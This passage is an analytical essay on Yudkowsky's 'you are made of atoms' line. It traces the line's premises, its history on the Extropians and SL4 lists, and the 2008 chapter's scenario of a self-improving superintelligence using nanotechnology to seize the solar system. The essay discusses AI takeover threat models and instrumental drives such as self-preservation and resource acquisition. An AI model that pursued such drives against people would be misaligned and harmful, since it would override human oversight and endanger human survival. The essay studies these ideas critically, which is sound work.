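# "You are made of atoms it can use for something else": where the line came from, how it spread, and whether it is right

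## What does the line say, and what does it assume?

The atoms line is Eliezer Yudkowsky's sentence about how an artificial intelligence (AI) could kill people without ill will. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." He drafted the sentence in 2006 and published it in 2008, and people who write about the dangers of AI have since repeated it in several wordings. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, calls it "Yudkowsky's aphorism". Like other aphorisms, it leaves its premises unstated, and most of the disagreement about it concerns those premises.

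Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote the sentence while at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in Palo Alto, California. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines become smart enough to make themselves smarter and leave human intelligence far behind.

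The line comes from Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. Yudkowsky applies it to an AI that has acquired molecular nanotechnology (hypothetical devices that build things by placing atoms precisely) and whose makers failed to give it goals that include people. Quotations usually omit that context, so "the AI" seems to mean any AI.

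### The terms

Yudkowsky's line is about a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, counts scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills as part of that work. His definition includes a machine that could outdo the best physicists at physics, the best diplomats at negotiation, and so on through the other professions, but it excludes IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which was good only at chess.

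A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives as one example an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such an AI might acquire boats and cameras, but only to help it count. The best-known imaginary AI of this type is the paperclip maximizer, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In Bostrom's 2003 version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and it starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

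"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's own term. In the draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) uses it for a set of techniques and for what they produce, an AI with motivations that its makers specified. He capitalises "Friendly" to distinguish it from ordinary friendliness. Earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he had glossed it as "benevolent". A Friendly AI, then, is one whose goals include what is good for humans. It might work on a cure for cancer because its goals give weight to human health. An unFriendly AI's goals do not include what is good for humans, so an AI like the sand-counter can be unFriendly without being hostile to anyone.

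What the sand-counter has is indifference: no goal for or against humans, so that they count for it only as means, as obstacles or as nothing. Two authors associated with MIRI, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give this an exact form. They divide the universe into *n* regions, write *s*ᵢ for the state of region *i*, and suppose that an agent ranks outcomes by adding up a score for each region:

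U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ, its score for that region, stays the same whatever happens there. A paperclip maximizer is indifferent to Paris in this sense, since the city's flourishing or ruin affects the total only through the paperclips that follow. Such an agent may still go into a region for resources to use somewhere else, unlike a neighbour who is indifferent in the everyday sense and leaves you alone.

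Finally, instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. An AI that calculates digits of pi and an AI that makes paperclips would both get further if they had more energy and nobody could switch them off. Bostrom lists five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. The atoms line concerns the last of these, with human beings as the resource.

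### From "can use" to "will use"

Yudkowsky states outright that the AI has no feeling towards you and that your body is matter it could use. He leaves the reader to infer that the AI will therefore use your atoms, since he writes only that it "can use" them.

Neither of the stated claims is very contentious. Yudkowsky stipulates that the AI has no feelings towards you, since he says just before the line that he is describing an unFriendly AI. The claim that bodies are usable matter is true if the technology is good enough, and Bostrom holds that with mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal. But the two claims together don't imply that the AI will kill you. I could melt down my neighbour's bicycle for the steel, and I have no feelings about the bicycle, but it doesn't follow that I will melt it down.

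Yudkowsky knew this. The same chapter describes what he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. Someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of them, without asking whether the superintelligence would have any motive to bake them. His first serious example is the argument that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity and that we should therefore not build one. He writes that this argument, as it stands, commits the fallacy because it relies on the unstated assumption that the AI would decide to wipe out humanity.

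To get from "can use" to "will use", one needs at least these premises:

1. The AI has goals that more matter would serve.
2. It is able to take the matter in human bodies.
3. Nothing in its goals counts against taking it.

If all of these assumptions hold and the AI acts effectively on its goals, it takes the matter. But each assumption can fail, and people who reject the line often disagree about which one does.

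The line assumes that the AI wants matter, and so that it has goals. Gallow remarks that much of our technology does its job without anything that deserves to be called desire. He grants the assumption for the sake of argument, then describes an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. This AI has no need to "re-purpose your atoms", and doing so would be irrational given its goal, because it would delay the milk. Bostrom, by contrast, describes an AI that could keep acquiring resources even after making the exactly 32 paperclips it was meant to make. It could use the resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if nothing else competes for the AI's effort, even a tiny gain is a reason to continue.

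The examples are compatible. In Gallow's, the goal itself makes delay bad, while in Bostrom's, the agent loses nothing it values by acquiring more. So an agent with a modest-sounding goal may still seek a lot of matter, though a superintelligence won't automatically do so. Whether matter is worth pursuing depends on the goal and on the alternatives. Gallow illustrates the general point with money. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he would rather have the time. It is easier to show that something would be valuable to *have* than that it is rational to *pursue*, and people arguing about AI treat the first as if it established the second. Read strictly, the atoms line means only that your atoms would be useful to the AI if it had them.

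The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) disagreed with Yudkowsky over the premise about ability. Yudkowsky had challenged him to say which of four statements he denied. One was a version of the atoms line with a paperclip maximizer in it, to which Caplan replied only "Agree". He rejected the next statement, that AIs might gain in capability very fast or end up with a very large lead, at least if it meant that this was plausible. He also rejected the conclusion that unFriendly AI is a critical problem. His reasons are debatable, and included doubt in 2016 that self-driving cars would arrive within ten years. But his position is coherent, because a reader can fully accept the line and still not worry if they think no AI will be strong enough to act on it.

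The remaining premise is that nothing in the AI's goals counts against taking the matter. An AI could spare people because their welfare is among its final goals, or because they are useful to it alive. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that the agents in their model do trade and cooperate, but only so long as this brings in more than taking the resources by force or other means would. Bostrom similarly observes that an AI that calculates pi would cooperate with us until it expected more digits from our destruction. An AI indifferent to human welfare could therefore still have a reason to spare people, but only while doing so served its goals better than destroying them. A little concern for humans may not be enough either, since Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that even an agent that values the state of the region where humans live may interfere with it.

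All this fits into one comparison. Let G be what a person's matter would add to the AI's goal. Let C be what the AI would spend on getting and processing it, including whatever the same effort would have earned elsewhere. And let L be what the AI would lose, by the standard of its own goals, through that person's death. It takes the matter if

G > C + L.

G is zero if more matter doesn't help achieve the goal, and C is in effect infinite if the AI can't take the matter. L is very large for a Friendly AI, but for an indifferent one it is only the person's usefulness, which may be nothing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises the work of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, includes a proviso of this form: highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, *provided* that the usefulness of the resources outweighs the cost of extraction. The atoms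 line has no such proviso and doesn't specify how large G and C are for something the size of a human being.

### Two readings

So far "use" has meant, literally, that an AI takes a body apart and makes something from it. Many people who quote the line mean something looser.

On the broad reading, the line means that an AI can be deadly without being hostile. It only has to pursue some goal effectively and give human survival no weight. The atoms are just an example, and Yudkowsky makes the same point without them elsewhere in the chapter, when he writes that natural selection "isn't friendly, nor does it hate you, nor will it leave you alone".

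On the literal reading, people die because an AI takes their bodies as raw material. This claim is much more specific because it includes a cause of death.

Yudkowsky's own statements combine a broad version of the claim with a literal one. In the list he put to Caplan, the item on instrumental convergence begins broadly, "an AI doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you", and then gives the literal version, in which a paperclip maximizer could make you into paperclips and so "leaving you alive represents an opportunity cost". That opportunity cost is what an AI would give up of its own goals by leaving humans alive and supplied. It can be far higher than the value of the atoms in a person's body, because a living person also needs farmland, air, water and a tolerable climate, and the AI may have other uses for those too.

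Bostrom separates the routes to disaster more carefully. He argues that an AI that calculates pi would in many situations have reason both to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats to itself, and he adds in a footnote that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". If an AI killed everyone because someone might switch it off, the broad reading would be right but the literal one would not, even if the AI used their bodies as material afterwards. The same goes for the AI that covers the fields with factories. The formal model does not favour the literal reading either, although it is sometimes natural to take it that way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that a powerful agent will have reason to reshape the *regions* humans occupy, and a region contains much more than its inhabitants.

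Objections, too, often apply to only one of the two readings. A commenter on Caplan's post, Brian, argued that dark matter would yield more atoms and energy than people would. If he is right, that is a problem for the literal reading but not for the other, since an AI that took the sunlight could still make people's harvests fail. Another commenter, mjgeddes, argued that an indifferent AI might well ignore us and move into space, where conditions suit it better. That would count against both readings, but only if the AI left the Earth largely unchanged.

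Only the literal reading, therefore, depends on how useful a human body is as material compared with rock, seawater and sunlight, and the broad reading could hold even if the body is of little use. What would kill people first also matters only to the literal reading, since an AI would have no living bodies to take if it had already removed people as rivals or wrecked the conditions they live in. The broad reading depends on which goals real AI systems will have, whether instrumental convergence holds for those goals, how capable the systems will become, and whether what they would lose by sparing us would outweigh any reason they have to do it. Whether the line is a good way to persuade people depends on both readings, because a listener who finds the literal claim absurd may reject the broad one too.

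## Where did the idea come from before the chapter?

Yudkowsky wrote about people ending up as spare atoms ten years before he drafted the atoms line, in a post arguing that superintelligence would be safe. He sent it on 3 December 1996 to Extropians, a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to escape the limits of human biology. List members were debating the Singularity, the moment when something smarter than a human comes into existence and begins to improve on itself. They called the resulting minds "Powers", a word from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

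### Why Powers would be ethical

When a member called Twirlip asked how he could be so sure of himself, Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Re: Singularity-worship* with his reasons for expecting Powers to be ethical. He argued that people do most things for the sake of something else. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue so they can blow their nose, which stops an itch that evolution has made unpleasant. Such chains usually end in a goal that came from evolution or upbringing, and Yudkowsky thought the goals evolution gave us had no justification at all. But a mind that questioned all its goals, as he thought a Power would do automatically, would ask whether any goal was self-justifying.

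He called that goal the Meaning of Life. He argued that if it exists, it is the same for everyone, much as an explanation of consciousness has to hold for all minds. A Power that hadn't found it yet would look for it as a temporary goal. The Power would then be ethical to the extent that the Meaning of Life, or the search for it, could override whatever goals its makers had built in.

At the end, Yudkowsky argued that if human lives have objective meaning, the Powers will know it. If they have none, he wrote, then "ethically speaking" he did not care whether people got "ground up for spare atoms". He believed that our lives do have meaning and concluded that the Powers "won't knock us off", though he admitted that part of his case was unpublished.

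So his remark about atoms was conditional, and he expected the condition to be false. He also later reversed his view of where the danger lay. In the 2008 chapter, people die because the makers of an AI failed to give it goals that include them. In 1996 he warned the makers not to "screw around with Laws of Robotics", meaning built-in rules like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, because the rules could backfire. Presumably he thought a rule might stop a Power from acting on the ethical truth once it had found it.

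Twirlip's side of the exchange is closer to the later view. Twirlip had asked why the Meaning of Life should be the same for every observer, and added, "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me." If the speaker were a superintelligence and the chicken were a person, the remark would be close to the atoms line. Yudkowsky took it only as a point about whether meaning is objective.

### "We're dead"

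Within two years, Yudkowsky had noticed that a Power could be perfectly ethical and still kill everyone. In *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he took back his earlier prediction that the Powers would be ethical. He wrote that he had made it without having any idea what "ethical" meant, and without seeing that the ultimate good "could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms".

He now thought that our fate depended on three questions about superintelligences. Do they still care about efficiency, and do they need atoms for anything? Do they consider humans valuable? If so, would they upgrade us by force? His answers come to roughly this:

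| Do they need atoms or other resources? | Do they value humans? | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | "We're dead" |
| Yes | Yes | They become superintelligences or stay human, whichever is more efficient |
| No | Yes | They become superintelligences if the upgrade is forced; otherwise they live in a simulated world until they grow up |
| No | No | They probably get all the computing capacity they want, or are left alone with their atoms |

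The first row is the closest Yudkowsky's early writing comes to the atoms line. It contains two of the line's three premises, and he assumed the third, that the AI would be able to take our matter. But he had no reason to expect the first row rather than another. He saw "excellent arguments" on both sides of all three questions, the arguments changed from month to month, and he had concluded that he didn't have "the vaguest idea".

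He firmly believed that a superintelligence would not keep goals that somebody had merely programmed in. Such goals have no deep justification, he thought, and a mind that keeps redesigning itself would sooner or later drop them. He gave an 85% chance that, at least for AIs that humans could design, there is a level of intelligence above which rational goals are certain to replace the programmed ones. Even if there was no such level, he thought this was nearly certain to happen.

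The same document lists sixteen ways in which ordinary humans might still be around after the Singularity, each with a rough probability. Yudkowsky gave a "moderate probability" to "leakage", in which superintelligences find our universe inhospitable, escape from it and leave the world untouched. Under "weird motivations", he considered superintelligences with essentially arbitrary goals, perhaps even goals that humans had programmed into them. He rated this "very slightly plausible" and warned that nobody must try it. But the paperclip maximizer and the unFriendly AI of the 2008 chapter are both superintelligences of this kind. So in 1998 he already believed that a superintelligence that needed atoms and did not value us would be fatal. He thought that if one came to exist, it would be because humans really weren't valuable, and hardly ever because a programmer had made a mistake.

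### Grey goo

Yudkowsky wanted to build such a thing quickly mainly because of molecular nanotechnology. K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) had introduced many futurists to replicators, tiny machines that would build copies of themselves out of the material around them. People called replicators that multiply out of control "grey goo". In December 1998 Yudkowsky told the list that if nuclear war didn't come first, "grey goo will get us a few years later", and that he wanted AI "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists". Billy Brown, a regular on the list, quoted these remarks and said he had never found the scenario plausible (Brown 1998). He pointed out that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, so designing one would be a huge problem for humans.

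Like the AI in the atoms line, grey goo would eat people without hating them, but it has no intelligence. In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky saw intelligence as the reason for hope, because a Power might decide to spare people, which goo cannot do.

Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, was on the same list and didn't want to rely on hope. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Bostrom (1998) argued that a superintelligence would be able to work out what humans mean by "good" and "right" and how we intend the words to apply to particular cases, and that its builders should therefore give it a moral system with a particular set of values. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". Two months later, in *Re: Posthuman mind control*, Yudkowsky (1999) praised Bostrom for imagining AIs that were reasonably unlike humans, but told him it was possible to write an AI with no initial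 goals. Yudkowsky thought goals were unnecessary and that it was simplest to leave them out.

### The thread of March 1999

The part of the disagreement that concerns atoms came to a head in a thread titled "Yudkowsky's AI (again)". Yudkowsky had estimated that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. He expected a nanotechnology war before 2015 and a self-improving AI around 2020, so he was "not being picky" about what sort of Singularity he would accept. Den Otter (1999) replied on 25 March that one had to be picky, because any Power other than oneself was an unacceptable threat. A human could not predict it and would be completely at its mercy. He proposed delaying the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, and meanwhile moving to Mars.

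Yudkowsky (1999) answered the same morning that he would rather take his chances with a Power than with "ravenous goo". He argued that if only one human could ever become a Power, everyone would sabotage everyone else, and den Otter's own chance of winning would be tiny. He thought it was better to build an AI as fast as possible and hope that it was benevolent. That afternoon he added that he would trust the AI he was planning over any human, himself included, because he knew how its motivations worked. He still expected ethics to come mostly from intelligence. He wrote to another member that people with enough intelligence would arrive "at the same truth no matter what ideas" they had started with, though he allowed that Powers might be sensitive to their starting conditions.

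Yudkowsky's last message of the day contains an early argument about the resources needed to spare humans. He suggested that a superintelligence might keep humans alive if killing them would scare other civilisations away from having Singularities of their own. Even if only one civilisation in a septillion (10²⁴) could find out what had happened to us, it would still be logical to use an octillionth (10⁻²⁷) of the available resources to run humans, because that fraction is a thousandth of the chance that anyone was watching. This gives an AI that doesn't value people a reason to spare them, as long as it cares whether other Singularities take place. Yudkowsky did not side with the humans at the time. He wrote that in that situation he would commit suicide to free up his share of the resources, unless even that might frighten someone off. Overall, he called our treatment by the Powers "a fifty-fifty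 coinflip".

Brown (1999) read this and was more optimistic, arguing on 26 March in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that there was little danger whether or not an AI could easily improve itself. If it could not, no single Power would ever get far ahead, and a whole society of improved minds would develop together. If it could, it would pass through nanotechnology to something more exotic before anyone noticed, and Brown couldn't see it "being concerned about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms".

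Bostrom (1999) replied the next day, "Why not?" If the AI is "better off (however slightly) with these atoms than without them", he wrote, we could all be dead, unless we had been wise enough to make sure that it was ethical. Brown had brought atoms into this exchange to dismiss them, and Yudkowsky had used them before either man. But Bostrom's sentence adds two things to Yudkowsky's table. The AI need not be short of atoms, since any gain from using ours would be reason enough to take them. And whether it cares about us depends on what its makers do beforehand, not on whether human life has objective value. On this second point, Bostrom in 1999 was closer to the atoms line than Yudkowsky, who later wrote it.

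Brown replied on 29 March that a superintelligence would invent its own ethics, which were more likely to be right than ours, but most of his message was about time. He supposed that an AI with moderately advanced nanotechnology would turn a few cubic metres of matter into a computer within hours and move into it. There it might think 10¹² times as fast as a human. (At that speed a single day would feel like about 2.7 billion years.) A project that took several days would seem unbearably slow, so the AI would not wait for machines to take the Earth apart. If physics allowed, it would move into some custom-made reality. Otherwise it would go wherever conditions suited it best, such as the surface of a neutron star, and there was "little chance it would want to stay here".

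Bostrom was talking about what an AI would gain from having our atoms, and Brown about what it would take to get them. Brown's reply works only if the AI itself has to wait. Yudkowsky had written the year before, in *Singularity Analysis*, that superintelligences don't get bored because they can delegate boring tasks to subprocesses. Such an AI could leave some machines behind to dismantle the Earth while it did something else.

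Another list member, Dan Clemmensen, argued against the idea that the AI would leave. He wrote that an AI in a hurry wouldn't want to spend time travelling, and that if it wanted a neutron star it could convert the sun. If it had to go, it would take as much mass and energy as it could, and find the best split between fuel and computing on the way. Brown (1999), in *RE: Migrating SI*, replied on 31 March that even the entire solar system is too small to make a neutron star. He conceded that an AI might strip the solar system before leaving, but only if it lacked morals, needed extreme physical conditions, couldn't travel faster than light, benefited from extra mass on the journey, and wanted to stay awake for the trip. He thought all of these conditions were questionable, some of them highly so.

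He was right about the sun, but the list of conditions is less convincing, because an AI that was dormant during the journey might still have a use for the mass when it arrived. Brown relied mainly on undiscovered physics. He argued that our best theories are known to be incomplete, so a superintelligence was bound to find new effects it could exploit. That is reasonable, but it gives no reason to think the new effects would make ordinary matter useless. People still argue over whether our atoms would be worth an AI's effort, now with better numbers than anyone in the thread had.

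### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

By 2000 it was common on the list to think that AI might kill everyone, and to be fairly calm about it. That March, den Otter teased Yudkowsky for sounding as if human extinction would be fine so long as the AIs found the meaning of life. Yudkowsky replied, as quoted in den Otter (2000), *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, that there was indeed "a significant chance" that AIs would wipe us out, but that we had to face that risk sooner or later, and facing it sooner left less time for something else to kill us first. Yudkowsky's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), which says that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors", helps to explain the calm. In September 2000, Osborn (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, predicted that any superintelligence "is going to eat us, one way or another", but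 expected most people to agree to it, because being absorbed into something greater would feel better than staying as they were.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, Yudkowsky described an AI that kills everyone in the course of an ordinary job, a scenario that nobody in these exchanges described. Someone asks the AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. To get more computing power for the task, the AI converts the entire solar system into computing material, "exterminating humanity along the way".

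The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI, calls this the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe and refers readers to section 5.2.6 of *Creating Friendly AI*, whose heading is "Subgoal Stomp". The term fits because the AI's final goal is a proof and computing power is only a subgoal, yet pursuing that subgoal destroys everything the people who asked for the proof cared about. Nobody had told the AI that they would never trade the solar system for a theorem.

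In the earlier talk of spare atoms, Yudkowsky's Powers of 1996 would have ground people up only if human life was objectively meaningless. The AI in the Riemann story has a use for matter whether or not human life has meaning, because more matter would help it achieve its goal, a harmless one that a mathematician might share. Like Bostrom's AI with its 32 paperclips, it has a finite task, but nobody knows beforehand how much computing the task will take.

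Yudkowsky attributed the story to an imaginary sceptic attacking somebody's one-paragraph definition of Friendliness, and did not yet treat it as a forecast. He thought the sceptic had overlooked that the story is alarming only because everybody who hears it, including the sceptic, knows at once that the AI has behaved badly. If programmers could build an AI that understood whatever in us makes this judgement, he thought, they might not need to compromise on the design. He was optimistic about this, and he no longer relied on intelligence alone to produce good behaviour.

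The idea may be older than the chapter. According to the LessWrong page, it "possibly originates", in slightly different words, with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The page doesn't give a date or a publication, so the attribution is plausible but unverified.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

The documents show Yudkowsky's view changing in stages. In 1996 he was confident that Powers would be ethical. In 1998 he professed ignorance, in 1999 he called it a coin flip, and by 2001 he was writing about how to design an AI to be benevolent. His own account, in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), is harsher. He describes his 2001 self as fighting a "rearguard action against the truth", conceding a little at a time without ever saying that he had been wrong. He had recommended Friendly AI as a precaution, "just to be sure". He still didn't think he knew whether a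 superintelligence that turned everything within its reach into paperclips could exist.

A science-fiction story that he was trying to write in about 2002 settled it, he writes. The plot involved a physical effect that narrowed down which futures could happen, although it had no mind and had not evolved. Until then he had contrasted two things, human intelligence and the natural selection that produced it. The effect gave him a third case, and he asked what all three had in common. He concluded that each is an "optimization process", which squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

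This removed the basis of the 1996 argument. If you think of an intelligent being as someone who wants things, it seems natural that a wiser being would question its wants and replace the bad ones. But if you think of it as a process that steers the future, its direction depends on how it ranks outcomes (its utility function, in decision theory). The same machinery with a different utility function would steer somewhere else, and more power would not correct the direction. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence could aim at anything, including paperclips, and "weird motivations" moved from the bottom of his list to the centre of the problem.

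He then re-examined an AI goal system he had designed in 1997 and decided that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". Roughly, it would have turned everything it could reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". The reason is presumably instrumental convergence, since an AI can gather computing power and energy before it knows its goal. His old temporary goal of searching for the Meaning of Life would have had the same effect, and the AI could have used up humans in the search.

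The dates in this account are uncertain. Yudkowsky warns that he can't bear to read his old writing, that he isn't sure in what order things happened "let alone what year", and that people who were there have already corrected him once. One commenter under the post recalled that most of the change had happened about a year earlier, and remembered being intensely relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. The documents partly support the commenter, since a near-book-length plan for making AI benevolent is a lot of work for a precaution. But they also fit Yudkowsky's claim that the last step came later, because the 2001 text treats the Riemann story as a debating point rather than as what an AI would do by default.

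Yudkowsky had been writing about AI and spare atoms for almost ten years by June 2006, when he defended a draft of the chapter against criticism on another mailing list, SL4 (Yudkowsky, 2006, *Re: Two draft papers*). None of these earlier documents contains the atoms line itself. A limited web search found no older version on SL4 either, though one could still be in the archives of SL4 or Extropians.

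## What argument did the line sum up in Yudkowsky's chapter?

On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky sent SL4 and several other mailing lists drafts of his two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, *Two draft papers*, 2006). One was about cognitive biases. He described the other, then called "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk", as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI. He asked people to report any gross mistakes because he might not have much time for further editing.

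The atoms line appears in a later draft, which Yudkowsky dated 31 August 2006 and which has the chapter's final title. It was probably in the June draft too. The economist Robin Hanson (2006) quoted passages from the June draft in *Two draft papers*, a reply under the same heading, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard also quoted from it. The passages they quoted reappear almost word for word in August, so Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have rewritten much. But neither of them quoted the atoms line, and he could have added it between drafts. The chapter is on pages 308 to 345 of the book, published in 2008.

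The line comes late in the chapter, under the heading "Threats and promises", and sums up two arguments. The words about hate and love refer back to Yudkowsky's warning, in the opening pages, against imagining an AI as a kind of person. The words about atoms belong to a story about how quickly an AI might gain control of the physical world.

### Neither hate nor love

People evolved to predict other people by imagining themselves in their place, and Yudkowsky thinks they do the same with minds that are nothing like theirs. He mentions old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monstrous insect-like alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked whether such an alien would find a woman attractive. In the film *The Matrix*, the computer program Agent Smith seems calm until he talks about humanity, when his face shows ordinary human disgust.

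Yudkowsky also cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil. Their subjects said that God could attend to many events at once, but when they retold stories about God, they had him doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same mistake less often. Yudkowsky concludes that people who know an AI is unlike a human still picture it as human. The experiment was about attention and location rather than motives, so it doesn't show that people expect an AI to hate them, though it makes it more plausible that they would do so without noticing.

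If you picture an AI as a person, you will probably expect it to kill people only out of anger, and you may feel safe if you can't think why it would be angry. You may also expect a very intelligent AI to be kind. Yudkowsky's line rules out both anger and kindness. At the end of the chapter, he similarly calls nature "not cruel, but indifferent" and adds that indifference is often hard to tell from hostility. His example is a tenth-century peasant with tuberculosis, who had no chance of inventing a cure.

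Yudkowsky treats an AI as an optimization process, asking what it steers towards rather than how it feels. If a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know, you can predict that you will end up at the airport even though you can't predict any of the turns. He thinks that if we know a superintelligence's target, we can predict the outcome in the same way.

### Rapid infrastructure

Yudkowsky begins his account of the threat by warning against detailed stories, then tells a fairly detailed one. Each added detail makes a story less likely to be true, yet people often find the more detailed version more probable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

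Yudkowsky's argument begins with the speed of thought. The fastest neurons observed fire 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. He infers that physics would allow a brain to run a million times as fast as ours without being smaller or colder. Such a brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

Yudkowsky uses an analogy to answer the obvious objection that such a mind would still have to wait for the rest of the world. It could think for a thousand years overnight while waiting for a reply to an email. He imagines a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only with mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. The people inside would put all their ingenuity into finding the shortest route to faster arms. Faster arms seem physically possible,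 since Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) analyses molecular manipulators that would carry out more than a million operations a second.

Yudkowsky sketches one route that an AI might take. It works out how proteins fold, has the molecules it needs delivered by courier, and uses simple protein machinery to make better machinery. He guesses that this would take about a week once the AI could solve the folding problem, which would give a mind of that speed more than 19,000 years to think. He admits that the scenario is only one he thought of, and he expects that the AI would find a better one with so much time. More generally, he claims that the AI would combine its abilities, as a hacker combines several minor weaknesses to take over a computer, and try another path whenever one was blocked.

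The AI would aim for what Yudkowsky calls rapid infrastructure, meaning any way of changing the physical world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular nanotechnology qualifies because its basic operations are fast, and because atoms are precise, ready-made parts that the machines could use to copy themselves. Copying makes the growth exponential. A kilogram of such machines would match the mass of the Earth after about 82 doublings, if it never ran short of energy or material. So an AI might want atoms as parts for its machines, whatever its final goal was.

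### What kills people in the scenario

From then on, events happen at the AI's pace, and it could "(potentially) rewrite the solar system unopposed". Yudkowsky writes that an unFriendly AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, without needing robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. This would be fatal for us unless the AI considered the effect on living things and people when choosing the new arrangement. The atoms line comes next, followed by a remark that the AI would have won before your neurons could finish thinking that you should do something.

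Yudkowsky's earlier example of a Toyota Corolla helps explain why the rearrangement would be fatal. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the car's atoms make a working car, and the same is true of a person. If an AI rearranges your atoms for a purpose that has nothing to do with you, the result will almost certainly not be a living human being.

The example also shows that the argument works only for an AI whose goal gives it a reason to rearrange everything, including our part of the solar system. People are already in one of the rare arrangements that keep them alive, and they stay in it if the AI leaves them and their surroundings alone.

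If the AI does have such a reason, it kills people by taking the matter. No war or plague comes first, because nobody can resist the AI and it has no need to remove people as threats. This is close to the literal reading of the line, although Yudkowsky doesn't specify whether the AI would take people's bodies before their air and fields.

Yudkowsky expects weaker AIs to be dangerous in other ways. If AIs were about as clever as human geniuses, he writes, a group of them might fight humanity as one nation fights another, and might win. People would then die because they were on the other side. He also considers AIs that come to dominate the world economically without a war. So the atoms line, in which people die because an AI uses their matter, describes an AI that is overwhelmingly stronger than we are.

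A Friendly AI with the same machines but a different goal could do as much good as the unFriendly one does harm. In the paragraph after the line, Yudkowsky suggests that it might make biological cells programmable instead of setting out to cure cancer. Programmable cells would deal with cancer, diabetes and obesity together.

### Getting far enough ahead

The AI has to become much more capable before anyone can react, or someone could still oppose it. Yudkowsky thinks this could happen because an AI could improve its own ability to improve. Humans learn, and their discoveries lead to more discoveries, but they haven't redesigned their own brains, whereas an AI could rewrite all of its code.

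He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942 out of layers of graphite and uranium. Whether the reaction could sustain itself depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th layer and the 57th. The team finished the 57th on 1 December, and the next day, when they had withdrawn the control rods far enough, the reaction sustained itself. The reaction did not grow at the slow, steady pace at which the builders had added material.

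In the case of an AI, *k* would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. One improvement then leads, counting itself, to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Yudkowsky contrasts a *k* of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006, a difference of about a tenth of one per cent. At the lower value, progress stops after a total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, improvements, while at the higher value there is no limit.

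The calculation shows how steady work could lead to a sudden jump. But it treats *k* as constant, and *k* might fall as the AI uses up the easy improvements. Yudkowsky writes that sharp jumps are likely in his opinion, but that he can't do a precise calculation and won't give "narrow confidence intervals".

Yudkowsky assumes very large jumps because he thinks the assumption is conservative, that it discourages people from building AIs they don't understand, and that such jumps are probable. The first two reasons are about prudence. Elsewhere he recommends that designers assume an AI will have absolute power, because if it would hurt you given magical abilities, its design is wrong whether or not it ever gets them. That is sensible advice, like designing a bridge for a heavier load than you expect. But it makes the scenario partly a stress test for designs, so anyone who quotes the atoms line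 as a forecast is relying on such jumps being probable.

### One AI ahead of all the others

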